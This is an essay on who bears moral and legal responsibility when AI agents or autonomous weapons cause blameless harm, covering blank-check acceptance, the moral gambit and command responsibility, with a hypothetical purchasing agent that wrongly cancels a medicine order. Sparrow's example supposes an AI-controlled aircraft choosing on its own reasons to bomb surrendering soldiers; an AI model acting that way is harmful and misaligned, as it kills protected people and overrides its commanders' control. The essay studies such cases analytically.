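# Who should answer for harm done by AI agents when no one is at fault: deployers, commanders and volunteers

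## What a responsibility gap is, and what kinds of responsibility could fill it

A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm for which no one can properly be held morally responsible. Philosophers first used the phrase for learning machines and autonomous weapons. They now also use it for AI agents, which are programs that receive a goal, work out the steps towards it and carry them out, such as ordering goods or sending messages, without asking a person to approve each step. Such an agent can do damage that nobody wanted and nobody could reasonably have prevented, and whoever suffers it will still want to know who answers for it.

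### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias explains that the operating manual (or common knowledge, for a candle) transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the device will do. When nobody has control, nobody is responsible. For example, suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a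 hole. People call that an accident, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance.

A learning machine has no such manual. Matthias imagined a second Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses this data to choose its route. It also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. The same goes for a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

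Programmers gradually lose control as programming techniques change. They can read and correct rules written out as symbols, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its makers can only probe with test inputs. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so one that keeps learning while in use has to make mistakes there. An agent also acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

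He dealt with moral responsibility and legal liability together, which hides the fact that a firm may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. His sandstorm example also shows that blameless accidents happened before learning machines existed, though on his argument these machines make them much more common.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. In his example, an aircraft under AI control bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and the weapon had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when an AI controlled the aircraft.

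Sparrow argues that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. And if the machine learns from its surroundings, it will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

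Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, just as whoever orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails for a weapon that picks its own targets, because the more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to blame the officer for it. The only candidate left is the machine itself, but holding it responsible would require being able to punish it. Punishment requires suffering, and no foreseeable machine would suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative. He thinks child soldiers present the same difficulty, because they are too autonomous for their commanders to control but have too little moral understanding to bear the guilt.

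This argument supports a ban only if we also accept that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks this is the least respect we owe an enemy, and that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Deploying the weapon therefore wrongs either the victims, because no one answers for their deaths, or the officer, because he is punished for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

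Only some of this carries over to commercial agents. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being hard to predict, it may be similar enough to artillery that the commander stays responsible. His argument requires a machine that truly chooses. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that few machines would qualify, because the machine must set its own ends and yet be incapable of pleasure and pain. The demand that someone be responsible for every death also belongs to the ethics of war, whereas in civilian life people accept that some accidents are no one's fault. Matthias's simpler point about prediction and control does apply to an agent buying stock.

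### The wholesaler's purchasing agent

Suppose a medical wholesaler uses an AI agent in its purchasing department. The company that built the agent is the developer, and the wholesaler, which uses it for its own purposes, is the deployer. A buyer who gives the agent tasks is the user, and a colleague whose job is to monitor it and approve large or unusual transactions is the supervisor. (Someone who runs an agent to manage her own email is deployer, user and supervisor.) The developer and the user both shape what the agent does, but neither fully controls the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent as working within nested instructions, with the developer's standing instructions in the background of every request the user makes.

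One Friday the buyer asks the agent to free some of the money tied up in slow-moving stock. The agent divides the job and passes parts of it to other agents, some of which belong to suppliers and a haulage firm. One forecasts demand, another renegotiates deliveries, and another looks for duplicate orders that inflate the forecast. At the fortieth step, an agent cancels a small clinic's order for an epilepsy medicine because it matches an order the clinic placed earlier that week, but the clinic had ordered the second batch for a new patient. The cancellation notice arrives after the clinic has closed for a long weekend. The patient goes three days without the medicine and has a severe seizure that causes a lasting injury.

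Everyone involved knew that agents sometimes go wrong, and they all took reasonable care. The developer had tested the agent on thousands of purchasing tasks and told customers about its known weaknesses. The wholesaler had run it beside human buyers for six months before relying on it. The supervisor read every alert, but this chain of actions raised none because each step stayed within the agent's limits and looked sensible by itself. Engineers who later went through the records found no bug, no break-in, and no missed precaution that a careful firm would have taken.

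The engineers' last finding may be wrong, since a careful firm might never let software cancel an order for medicine. If so, the wholesaler was negligent, meaning that it failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. It would then be at fault in the ordinary sense, which is to do wrong, or fail to do a required act, without justification or excuse. Many supposed responsibility gaps probably turn out to be cases of ordinary fault once someone examines the precautions closely. The difficult cases are those that remain, and the wholesaler's is, by assumption, one of them.

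### Control and knowledge over forty steps

Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to deserve blame, unless his ignorance was itself his fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign. The condition therefore covers what a person should have known as well as what he knew, and writers often state it as a requirement that the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

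They disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have foreseen that this kind of injury might follow, others that he need only have foreseen that someone might get hurt. The difference matters a lot for AI agents. The wholesaler foresaw that some order would go wrong one day, but not that someone with epilepsy would go untreated. On the looser reading, it had the relevant knowledge. The 2025 handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reasons similarly when it denies that loss of control alone opens a gap but allows that there can be one where the harm was unforeseeable. Even on the looser reading, though, taking a small known risk with due care is not obviously wrong.

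On an influential account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, control depends on whether the behaviour came from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. The buyer's typing came from such a process, but the cancellation forty steps later came from a different one, which the buyer did not control. The same entry gives P. F. Strawson's explanation of why this should matter to blame: resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference, and someone who shows that an injury was unforeseen and accidental shows that he was not indifferent. On learning the facts, the patient would find no one's indifference to resent.

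Closer supervision does not solve the problem, for reasons Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A person who approves every action regains control but loses the reason for having an agent. A person who reviews overall patterns sees them too late when the harm shows only in the sum of many small actions. Hand-offs between agents make supervision harder still. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind doubt that anyone can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several delegations away. They add that small misreadings of what the user wanted pass from agent to agent, because each one carries out any request that does not break a hard safety rule. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the coordinating agent has authority but little view of how its sub-agents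 reason, while a sub-agent controls its own task but lacks the wider context. In the wholesaler's chain, the agent that cancelled the order had no way of knowing about the new patient.

The length of a chain of steps can by itself also make the knowledge condition harder to meet. If each step goes right 999 times in 1,000 and errors are independent, forty steps in a row go right with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 0.96, so roughly one chain in 25 contains a mistake. Most of these mistakes will be harmless. The wholesaler can know this rate exactly without knowing which chain will fail, at which step, or whom it will hurt. Matthias dismissed such statistics as useless for settling responsibility because they guarantee nothing about a single case. That seems right about blame, but it is doubtful for payment, since a firm that knows its error rate can insure against it.

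A responsibility gap is different from a failure to trace the culprit, though people easily confuse the two. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent's request to an outside service but not that another agent had set the task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when agents trigger each other's actions, responsibility spreads over owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute cleanly. In such cases there may well be someone to blame. The handbook chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum that somebody dropped, where that person deserves a reprimand but is long gone. It also recalls the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives after several people had each done something wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of working out each person's share the problem of many hands. Better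 records would help with both problems, but they would not close the gap in the wholesaler's case, where the engineers have complete records and can find nobody at fault.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Calling the wholesaler responsible for the patient's injury could mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort these meanings using a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table follows their division, with answerability as a separate entry.

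| Kind | Meaning | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being one of the conditions that together produced the harm | Developer, wholesaler and buyer all have it, and so do the agents |
| Duties of a role | Tasks and obligations that come with a position | The supervisor had to read alerts, the wholesaler had to test; both did |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving resentment, censure or punishment for what one did | Apparently nobody |
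| Answerability | A moral duty to explain oneself to those harmed and, where fitting, to apologise or make amends | Disputed |
| Legal liability | Being open to a legal burden, such as paying compensation or being punished | Depends on the law in force |

In ordinary life, a person can bear one of these kinds of responsibility without another. A laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and so breaks a tube of poison, causes her colleagues' deaths but does not deserve blame for them, as she fully would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. A person can also be answerable without being blameworthy. On the account of Baum and colleagues, someone who owes an answer may offer a justification, which shows that the conduct was not wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. They may be blamed only if both fail. A person can also be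 liable without being at fault. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or negligence, and under vicarious liability an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

Mixing up the kinds of responsibility usually harms the person closest to the accident. Porter and colleagues warn that people move from "she was the last human involved" to "she is to blame", and so make a scapegoat of an operator who had little control while others escape blame. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the crash. In the wholesaler's firm, the scapegoat would be the supervisor. Porter and colleagues note that AI systems are not legal persons and, on the standard view, are not moral agents either, so the software cannot be held responsible in her place.

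Blameworthiness is the empty place in the table. Four replies either assign it to a human or a firm or offer the victim something else instead. Someone can accept responsibility by declaring, before any harm occurs, that she will be responsible for whatever the system does. Someone can bear it by holding a commanding office, as military superiors answer in law for crimes of subordinates they failed to control. The deployer can be strictly liable and pay for the harm however careful it was. Or the deployer can owe the injured patient an answer without deserving blame. The view that only those at fault may be blamed conflicts with all attempts to blame the careful.

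Champagne and Tonkens, who defend advance acceptance, say openly that the link it creates between a person and a machine's deeds is one that people make rather than discover. We can ask whether the same is true of the other replies, on which the wholesaler or one of its directors is responsible. Was that party responsible for the injury all along, or are we merely appointing someone because the patient would otherwise have nobody to turn to?

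## Accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong

The most direct way to give the patient someone to blame is for a person to agree in advance to be responsible. On this view, one of the wholesaler's directors becomes responsible by saying that she will be, much as people acquire duties by making promises. Philosophers call the ability to change duties or permissions in this way a normative power. Consent is another example, since agreeing to an operation gives the surgeon permission to cut.

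### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens worked out this idea for war, in reply to Sparrow. They accept most of his argument but think he overlooked one candidate. A president or general could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do, even if nothing except that agreement connects her to the harm. (They do not endorse using such weapons. Their claim is only that if an army does use them, someone can fairly take the blame.)

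They start from the fact that people create some relations simply by agreeing on them. The word "chair" stands for chairs because English speakers use it that way, and nobody could discover the link by examining chairs. In the same way, they argue, a community can attach a robot's deeds to someone who did not cause them. They admit that scapegoating also works this way, but the officer, unlike a scapegoat, gives informed consent. She knows that the machines make their own decisions and signs anyway. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the responsibility arguably passes to whoever forced her.

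An officer might agree to this in exchange for the prestige of high office, even though she gives up part of her freedom, because her future then depends on machines she does not control. Champagne and Tonkens add that she should also receive the praise when a robot does something admirable, though they concede that this is less intuitive. Praise is a useful test of the proposal. Few people would give an officer a medal for a rescue that a robot thought of while she was asleep. If signing the agreement does not entitle her to that credit, it is hard to see how it could justify sending her to prison.

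The proposal's last rule is that the army does not deploy the robots if nobody signs. An officer who finds the risks too unclear should refuse to sign. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since their answers alone might stop the development of these weapons. The blank check is therefore meant to keep bad systems out of use as well as to identify someone to punish.

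A cynic could object that whenever one officer goes to prison, another ambitious one will volunteer to sign and the killing will start again. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from disasters, so anyone in a prominent position would be less likely to sign after each one. They also call the cynic inconsistent for assuming that leaders will repeat massacres whatever happened last time but would all obey a ban. That charge is fair, but it shows only that a ban may be no more reliable than a signature. How much people learn probably depends on what they stand to gain. An AI purchasing agent that saves money every week and hurts someone once every several years would attract volunteers indefinitely.

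### Why the acceptance has to come first

In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extended the blank check from weapons to all autonomous robots. They sort the ways of making a human answer for a robot by who proposes it and whether they do so before or after the harm.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
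|---|---|---|
| The person offers | Blank check | Martyrdom |
| Other people impose it | Framing | Scapegoating |

They also consider blaming the robot itself as if it could suffer, which they call pretense. They compare this to medieval animal trials, such as the 1386 trial at Falaise, which ended with a pig being hanged in men's clothes.

Framing and scapegoating are unjust because the choice of target is arbitrary. The martyr volunteers, but Champagne and Tonkens would still turn him away, as we would turn away a film star who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. Unlike them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks people can also make themselves answerable after the harm, but he denies that any declaration can make a faultless person a fitting target of blame.

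Champagne and Tonkens give two reasons for insisting that people accept responsibility in advance. The first is that it connects the signer to the harm. If a robot cannot start until someone vouches for it, the harm would not have happened without her signature, whereas it would have happened with or without the martyr's offer. This is a stronger link than the bare agreement in their earlier paper. The second reason is deterrence, since someone who will take the blame for a robot has a reason to train and test it for longer while she can still prevent harm.

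The deterrent might be so strong that life-saving machines go unused because nobody is willing to accept responsibility for them. Champagne and Tonkens answer that less autonomous machines might provide most or all of the same benefits. This is doubtful for AI agents, whose usefulness depends on their autonomy.

They point out that vouching is already common. Parents vouch for their grown children on mortgages, and senior researchers answer for their assistants' work. But vouching usually creates a different kind of responsibility from the one they need. If a son stops paying his mortgage, his parents are liable to the bank for the money, but nobody thinks they are to blame.

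Champagne and Tonkens get from vouching to blame by adding that whoever switches on an autonomous robot knows it might do harm, perhaps of a kind nobody has seen before. They argue that we can blame people for recklessly releasing something they know to be unpredictable. That is true, but a reckless person is at fault in the ordinary sense and would deserve blame even if she had signed nothing. Her signature only proves what she knew. If she took every reasonable precaution, she was not reckless, and her signature alone has to justify blaming her.

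### Whether a job can require it

The best-known example in Champagne and Tonkens is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what her officers do even when no clear causal chain leads back to her. She agreed to this when she accepted her post. In the same way, they say, accepting blame for the robots would be a "nonnegotiable condition" of high office. Champagne and Tonkens later allowed that an ordinary job in an office or a research laboratory could carry the same responsibility, as long as the terms are clear to whoever takes it.

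Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who write about the ethics of autonomous weapons, think that responsibility of this sort can never come with a job. Their 2022 proposal, the "moral gambit", begins with four conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for an outcome:

- she intended it;
- her decision or action caused it;
- she understood what the effects would be and what they meant morally;
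- she was free to choose differently.

They leave the last condition to the debate about free will. AI systems make the other three hard to meet, partly because the systems are hard to predict and partly because people can intend something without intending what it causes.

Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility attached to a rank is only nominal. It falls on the officer because of her position, whatever she intended or decided, so it can easily make her a scapegoat. They want a responsibility that she can accept as a judgement on her own character, not as a representative of the army. Nobody can fairly impose this on her when the weapon's behaviour was impossible to predict. But she can take the gambit, which is to use the weapon in the hope that it will do nothing unexpected and accept moral responsibility if it does. Her superiors cannot order her to take it, and she can take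 it only if she is free not to use the weapon.

The gambit sets a better standard for consent than enlistment does, because the officer accepts responsibility for a particular weapon in a particular operation. A captain who joined the navy at twenty agreed to all its terms at once, perhaps decades before anyone designed the weapon. But the standard is hard to meet, because an officer who expects to lose a promotion if she refuses is not choosing very freely.

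However, the volunteer did not intend or foresee the harm any more than an officer who had the responsibility forced on her. If it is wrong to hold the unwilling officer responsible because she lacked intention and knowledge, it is unclear why willingness would make it right to hold the volunteer responsible. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that the volunteer knowingly and intentionally took the risk. But then she answers only for her decision to take the risk, which may have been a good one.

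Baum and colleagues think that the duty to guard against harm comes with the role and needs no signature. A driver must guard against collisions because she is driving, even if she never agreed to. Someone who deploys an AI agent has a similar duty, and if she cannot make it possible to oversee the agent properly, she must delay deploying it. This gives much the same protection as Champagne and Tonkens's rule against deploying systems no one has signed for. But it leaves the victim with no one to blame when the person in the role has done everything the duty required.

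### Betting with other people's lives

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They classify weapons by purpose, so one built to disable equipment counts as non-lethal even though it might kill someone by accident. They think it would be wrong for an officer to use an unpredictable lethal weapon, even if she is willing to take the blame, because she would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so she may not use a weapon that might fail to distinguish them from soldiers. Enemy soldiers are a harder case because they may have given up their right not to be killed. But Taddeo and Blanchard argue that even these soldiers expect to be killed intentionally and within the rules of war, not because an officer took a chance on an unpredictable weapon.

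The point about soldiers depends on the rules of war, but the worry about betting with other people's lives also applies to a medical wholesaler. A director who signs for the purchasing agent risks her reputation, while patients who signed nothing risk their health. Champagne and Tonkens reply to such worries that almost every action puts other people at some risk, so getting everyone's consent would be impossible. That seems right, but it means that the signature settles only who answers for the agent's mistakes and does not make the risk acceptable. Whether the wholesaler may use the agent depends on such things as how often it goes wrong compared with human buyers, who also cancel the wrong orders.

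Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations for the weapons they do permit, mostly about giving the volunteer the information and support she needs. Armies should buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly, instead of opaque ones with an explanation added afterwards. They should assess how predictable each weapon is, make sure that whoever decides to use it understands the technology and where it will be used, and pass on what they know about its design and purchase. They should also justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits, reduce the chance of accidental deaths, set up a process for putting mistakes right, and audit the weapons and how they acquire and deploy them.

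Much of the burden therefore falls on the institution, because an officer cannot make an informed decision about a weapon if the army withholds the weapon's test results. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski doubts that real military institutions would meet this burden. A wholesaler would also find it hard to follow the recommendation about interpretable systems, because today's AI agents run on neural networks, which are hard to interpret.

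### Sharing the burden

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, would rather divide responsibility among everyone who knowingly brought an opaque system into use than have one person accept it all in advance. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a diagnostic AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the AI and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay.

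Lang and colleagues identify four responsibilities that are hard to fulfil when nobody can see how a system reaches its conclusions. The system's developers should take responsibility for anticipating where it will fail and preventing repeats of the same error. Doctors and hospitals should take responsibility for explaining its diagnoses to patients and accounting for the harm afterwards. A New York hospital wrongly discharged a twelve-year-old boy, who soon died of sepsis. It then introduced new checks before discharging patients. Lang and colleagues see these checks as something the hospital owed to the boy and his family, as well as a protection for future patients.

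Lang and colleagues also try to explain why blameless people ought to volunteer. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty requires, and normally we do nothing wrong by leaving it undone. They borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen the idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person does wrong by leaving such an act undone, but can't be blamed for it. They think doctors and developers are in this position because they chose a system knowing that its errors would be hard to predict or explain. The radiologist may object that he had to defer to the more accurate system and now has to take responsibility for the result. Lang and colleagues admit that this is harsh, and rely on sharing the responsibility to make it bearable.

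Lang and colleagues ask mostly for practical steps. The radiologist explains and apologises, the hospital helps with the family's losses, and the developer studies the error and improves the system. None of this requires that anyone deserve blame. But in their sample apology, the radiologist also says that he failed in his duty to protect the patient's health, which seems untrue if he was right to defer. They leave open whether their approach suits other fields, but think it may work where an organisation has a clear structure, as a wholesaler usually does.

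Several recent proposals about AI agents apply the same idea inside firms by giving every agent or task a human owner. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls for a "Responsibility Anchor", a person or official role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains in a piece of software. Agents can do the work but cannot accept that risk. The owner must be able to reject the risk for their acceptance to count.

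*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, assigns ownership task by task. For example, an agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but the finance department remains in charge of booking and payment. The paper also warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, which makes them formally responsible without giving them any real power.

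The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted every agent to have a clear human owner who could switch it off, but they also said that deployers find it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. An owner who accepts responsibility for fifty agents may know very little about most of them, so poorly informed consent may be common.

Owners also leave or die. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines that people trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep relying on it after its owner has gone. Champagne and Tonkens require a signature before someone switches a system on. For an agent that runs for years, someone would have to sign again whenever the owner changes, and probably whenever the developer replaces the underlying model.

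### The wholesaler's signature

Suppose the wholesaler had adopted a blank check. Before the launch, the director of operations publishes a statement that describes the purchasing agent, gives its error rate from the six-month trial and says that she will answer for whatever it does. Under the firm's rules, no one may start the agent without her signature, and she can refuse to sign or bar the agent from handling certain orders.

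This would have protected the supervisor who read every alert, because nobody would have looked for a culprit among the staff after the seizure. The director, knowing that she would have to answer for any harm, might well also have asked whether software should be able to cancel an order for medicine at all. If she had then forbidden such cancellations, the patient would not have been injured.

The arrangement works much less well if the firm writes the acceptance of responsibility into the supervisor's contract. She cannot stop the deployment, she has seen less of the test results than the director, and she may lose her job if she refuses. On Taddeo and Blanchard's account, she has not taken a gambit. Champagne and Tonkens could call her acceptance a term of the job, but they also require consent to be informed and unforced, which counts against that reply.

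If a firm requires someone to sign for an agent but runs it without a signature, the firm breaks its own rule. That is an ordinary fault, at least if the rule exists to protect people like the patient, so there may be no responsibility gap to fill. Requiring a signature can therefore reduce the number of gaps even if a signature cannot make anyone blameworthy.

When the director has signed and everyone has taken care, the patient can hold her to what she promised. She owes an explanation and an apology, and perhaps money or her resignation, depending on the promise. It is less clear that the patient has reason to resent her, since testing the agent for six months and then putting her name to it shows neither ill will nor indifference.

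## Holding a commander responsible for what a machine does

A military commander answers for what her soldiers do because of the office she holds, not because she approved each act. Most people accept this even though no commander can control every shot. If this is fair when the subordinates are soldiers who make their own decisions, perhaps it is also fair when they are machines.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler 2026) makes the current case for this view. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. If the crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep, the Navy relieves her of command. Champagne and Tonkens rely on a similar example. US Army policy, quoted in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019), makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". Filler thinks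 delegating a task to a machine does not change this responsibility. When events move too fast for anyone to intervene, the commander's responsibility shifts to what she decided beforehand, such as which targets the weapon may attack and within what limits.

But losing a command is different from deserving blame. The Navy might remove a captain because her crew no longer trusts her, much as a football club dismisses a manager after a run of bad luck. Filler says the captain loses her ship because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her, and he attributes any gap that AI creates to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. So he does not really defend holding faultless officers responsible, and his argument does not cover an officer who understood her weapon, tested it and restricted its use, but whose weapon still killed the wrong people.

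### Yamashita, the Rome Statute and Bemba

Criminal law has a separate rule for commanders, called command responsibility or superior responsibility. Its most famous early case concerned Tomoyuki Yamashita, the general who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. American prosecutors listed 123 crimes by his troops, beginning with a massacre in Batangas province that they said had more than 25,000 victims. They charged Yamashita with failing to control his men, without alleging that he had committed, ordered or even known about any of these crimes. A commission of five American officers sentenced him to hang.

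In 1946 the US Supreme Court let the verdict against Yamashita stand. The majority reasoned that the laws protecting civilians and prisoners would largely fail if a general could go unpunished for neglecting to restrain his army. A general therefore had a duty to take whatever protective measures were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances, and would be innocent if he did. The majority declined to examine whether Yamashita had done so and left that to the commission.

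Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, thought the victors were punishing Yamashita for disorganisation that they had largely caused. American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and broken up his army, and according to the defence, the naval troops who massacred civilians in Manila had ignored his orders to withdraw. Murphy said the case would be entirely different if Yamashita had known of the atrocities. Justice Wiley Rutledge also dissented, mainly because he thought the trial was unfair. In *Application of Homma* (1946), a US Supreme Court case about another Japanese general, Murphy warned with Rutledge's agreement that a "procession of judicial lynchings" might follow. An officer who loses contact with an autonomous weapon is in a similar position to Yamashita as Murphy described him, except that she may have sent the weapon out knowing that contact could fail.

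The modern rule is more exact. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that set up the court, applies to military commanders and, on slightly more lenient terms, to civilian superiors.

| Element | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| Control | She had effective command or authority over the forces | She had effective authority over the subordinates, and the crimes concerned activities within her responsibility and control |
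| Crime | The forces committed a crime that the court can try, as a result of her failure to control them properly | The same, for her subordinates |
| Knowledge | She knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to | She knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it |
| Failure to act | She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for prosecution | The same |

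A commander can therefore be guilty of crimes she did not know about, but only if she should have known. The trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba showed how much the phrase "within her power" also matters in practice. Bemba led a Congolese militia whose soldiers killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him unanimously in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison (International Justice Monitor, 2018), but the appeal judges acquitted him in June 2018.

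The ICC acquitted Bemba because the trial judges had convicted him of some acts that were outside the charges, and had made errors in deciding whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, the three judges in the majority thought he faced real limits on what he could do. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) adds that findings of fact had to be "clear and unassailable". Many people criticised the acquittal harshly. But whether or not the majority read the evidence correctly, they did not think being in charge was enough to convict Bemba, and they considered what he could actually have done.

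### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Some lawyers would apply this rule to autonomous weapons by treating the weapon as the subordinate. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) argues that this does not work.

The first difficulty is control. International courts ask whether a superior had the "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes or to report them. They consider, for example, whether people obeyed her orders and whether she could promote, replace or discipline them. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias point out that an officer can also withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict where it operates. Spadaro replies that this is true of every weapon, and nobody proposes to treat the others as subordinates. When an army trains soldiers, it relies on their common sense and basic morality, and it can threaten punishment if training is not enough.

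A bigger obstacle is that a commander is guilty under Article 28 only if her subordinates committed a crime, and war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. A drone that bombs surrendering soldiers does something forbidden, but it has neither, so it commits no crime. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the drone to a soldier who has an excuse. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, he may escape punishment, but the superior who failed to stop him can still be guilty. They conclude that the forbidden act is enough to make the commander guilty. Spadaro objects that excuses are for exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form the intent. The comparison seems stronger morally than legally. Civilians need protection from the sick soldier and the drone for the same reason, but a criminal court has to apply the definition of the crime as it stands.

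This obstacle remains even if we treat the weapon as a tool and its human operator as the subordinate. Suppose a lieutenant under a colonel's command launches a drone, and it attacks civilians he never meant to harm. Because the lieutenant lacked the required intent, he committed no war crime, so there is no crime the colonel could be responsible for.

Article 28 also expects commanders to punish offenders or hand them over for prosecution, but a drone can't be tried or punished. Spadaro infers that no officer can have effective control over a drone in the legal sense. That inference seems too quick, because the courts' definition requires the ability to prevent or punish crimes, not both, and an officer who can ground a drone can prevent its next attack.

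The comparison works best for knowledge, and the rule is more useful for preventing a second disaster than a first. The first time a weapon malfunctions, probably nobody has the knowledge that a war crime requires. After that, as Spadaro says, the officer and her operators have been warned. If she lets them keep using the weapon and they knowingly cause more unlawful deaths, she can be responsible for their crimes. To avoid this, she may have to withdraw the weapon until someone has reprogrammed it.

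States could change the rule of command responsibility by amending the Rome Statute, signing a new treaty or rewriting their military manuals. Spadaro opposes this because it would make whoever was nominally in control liable every time, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt. Critics already complain that people who merely failed to act are convicted under the rule of the same crimes as the killers. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over each weapon to be directly responsible for the wrongs it causes.

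Even if a court accepted that a drone was a subordinate and that its attack counted as a crime, Article 28 would not make the commander liable if she had taken all necessary and reasonable measures. The same is true when her subordinates are soldiers. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their own fault, so it cannot determine who should answer for harm when nobody was at fault.

Ordinary people seem more willing than lawyers to blame the commander. Oimann and Salatino (2025) review an experiment in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. German and American participants held the commander more responsible when she sent an autonomous aircraft than when she sent a human pilot, while Japanese participants held her equally responsible in both cases. But all three groups held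 her less responsible than a human pilot who killed the soldiers himself, so they transferred only part of the pilot's responsibility to her.

It is less clear whether commanders feel responsible. In experiments by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, people who gave orders and people who carried them out both had a weaker sense of having caused the result. Researchers usually measure this sense by asking people how much time passed between an action and its effect, because the interval seems shorter to those who feel they caused it. In a later experiment, though, people said they felt more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human. Oimann and Salatino conclude that applying command responsibility to AI is sound in theory but needs caution in practice. A commander may be responsible without feeling responsible, but the rule is then less likely to change what she does.

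### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Some philosophers assign responsibility according to what the humans contributed, whether or not the machine can be a criminal. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues that the military hierarchy distributes responsibility and limits the autonomy of those lower down. An autonomous weapon would be another agent within this hierarchy. Its developers would be responsible to the extent that its design produced the harm, and military and civilian superiors to the extent that they enabled the harm or failed to constrain the weapon. This divides blame well among people who each did something wrong, but if the developers and superiors were all careful, there is no blame to divide, even if they all contributed to the harm.

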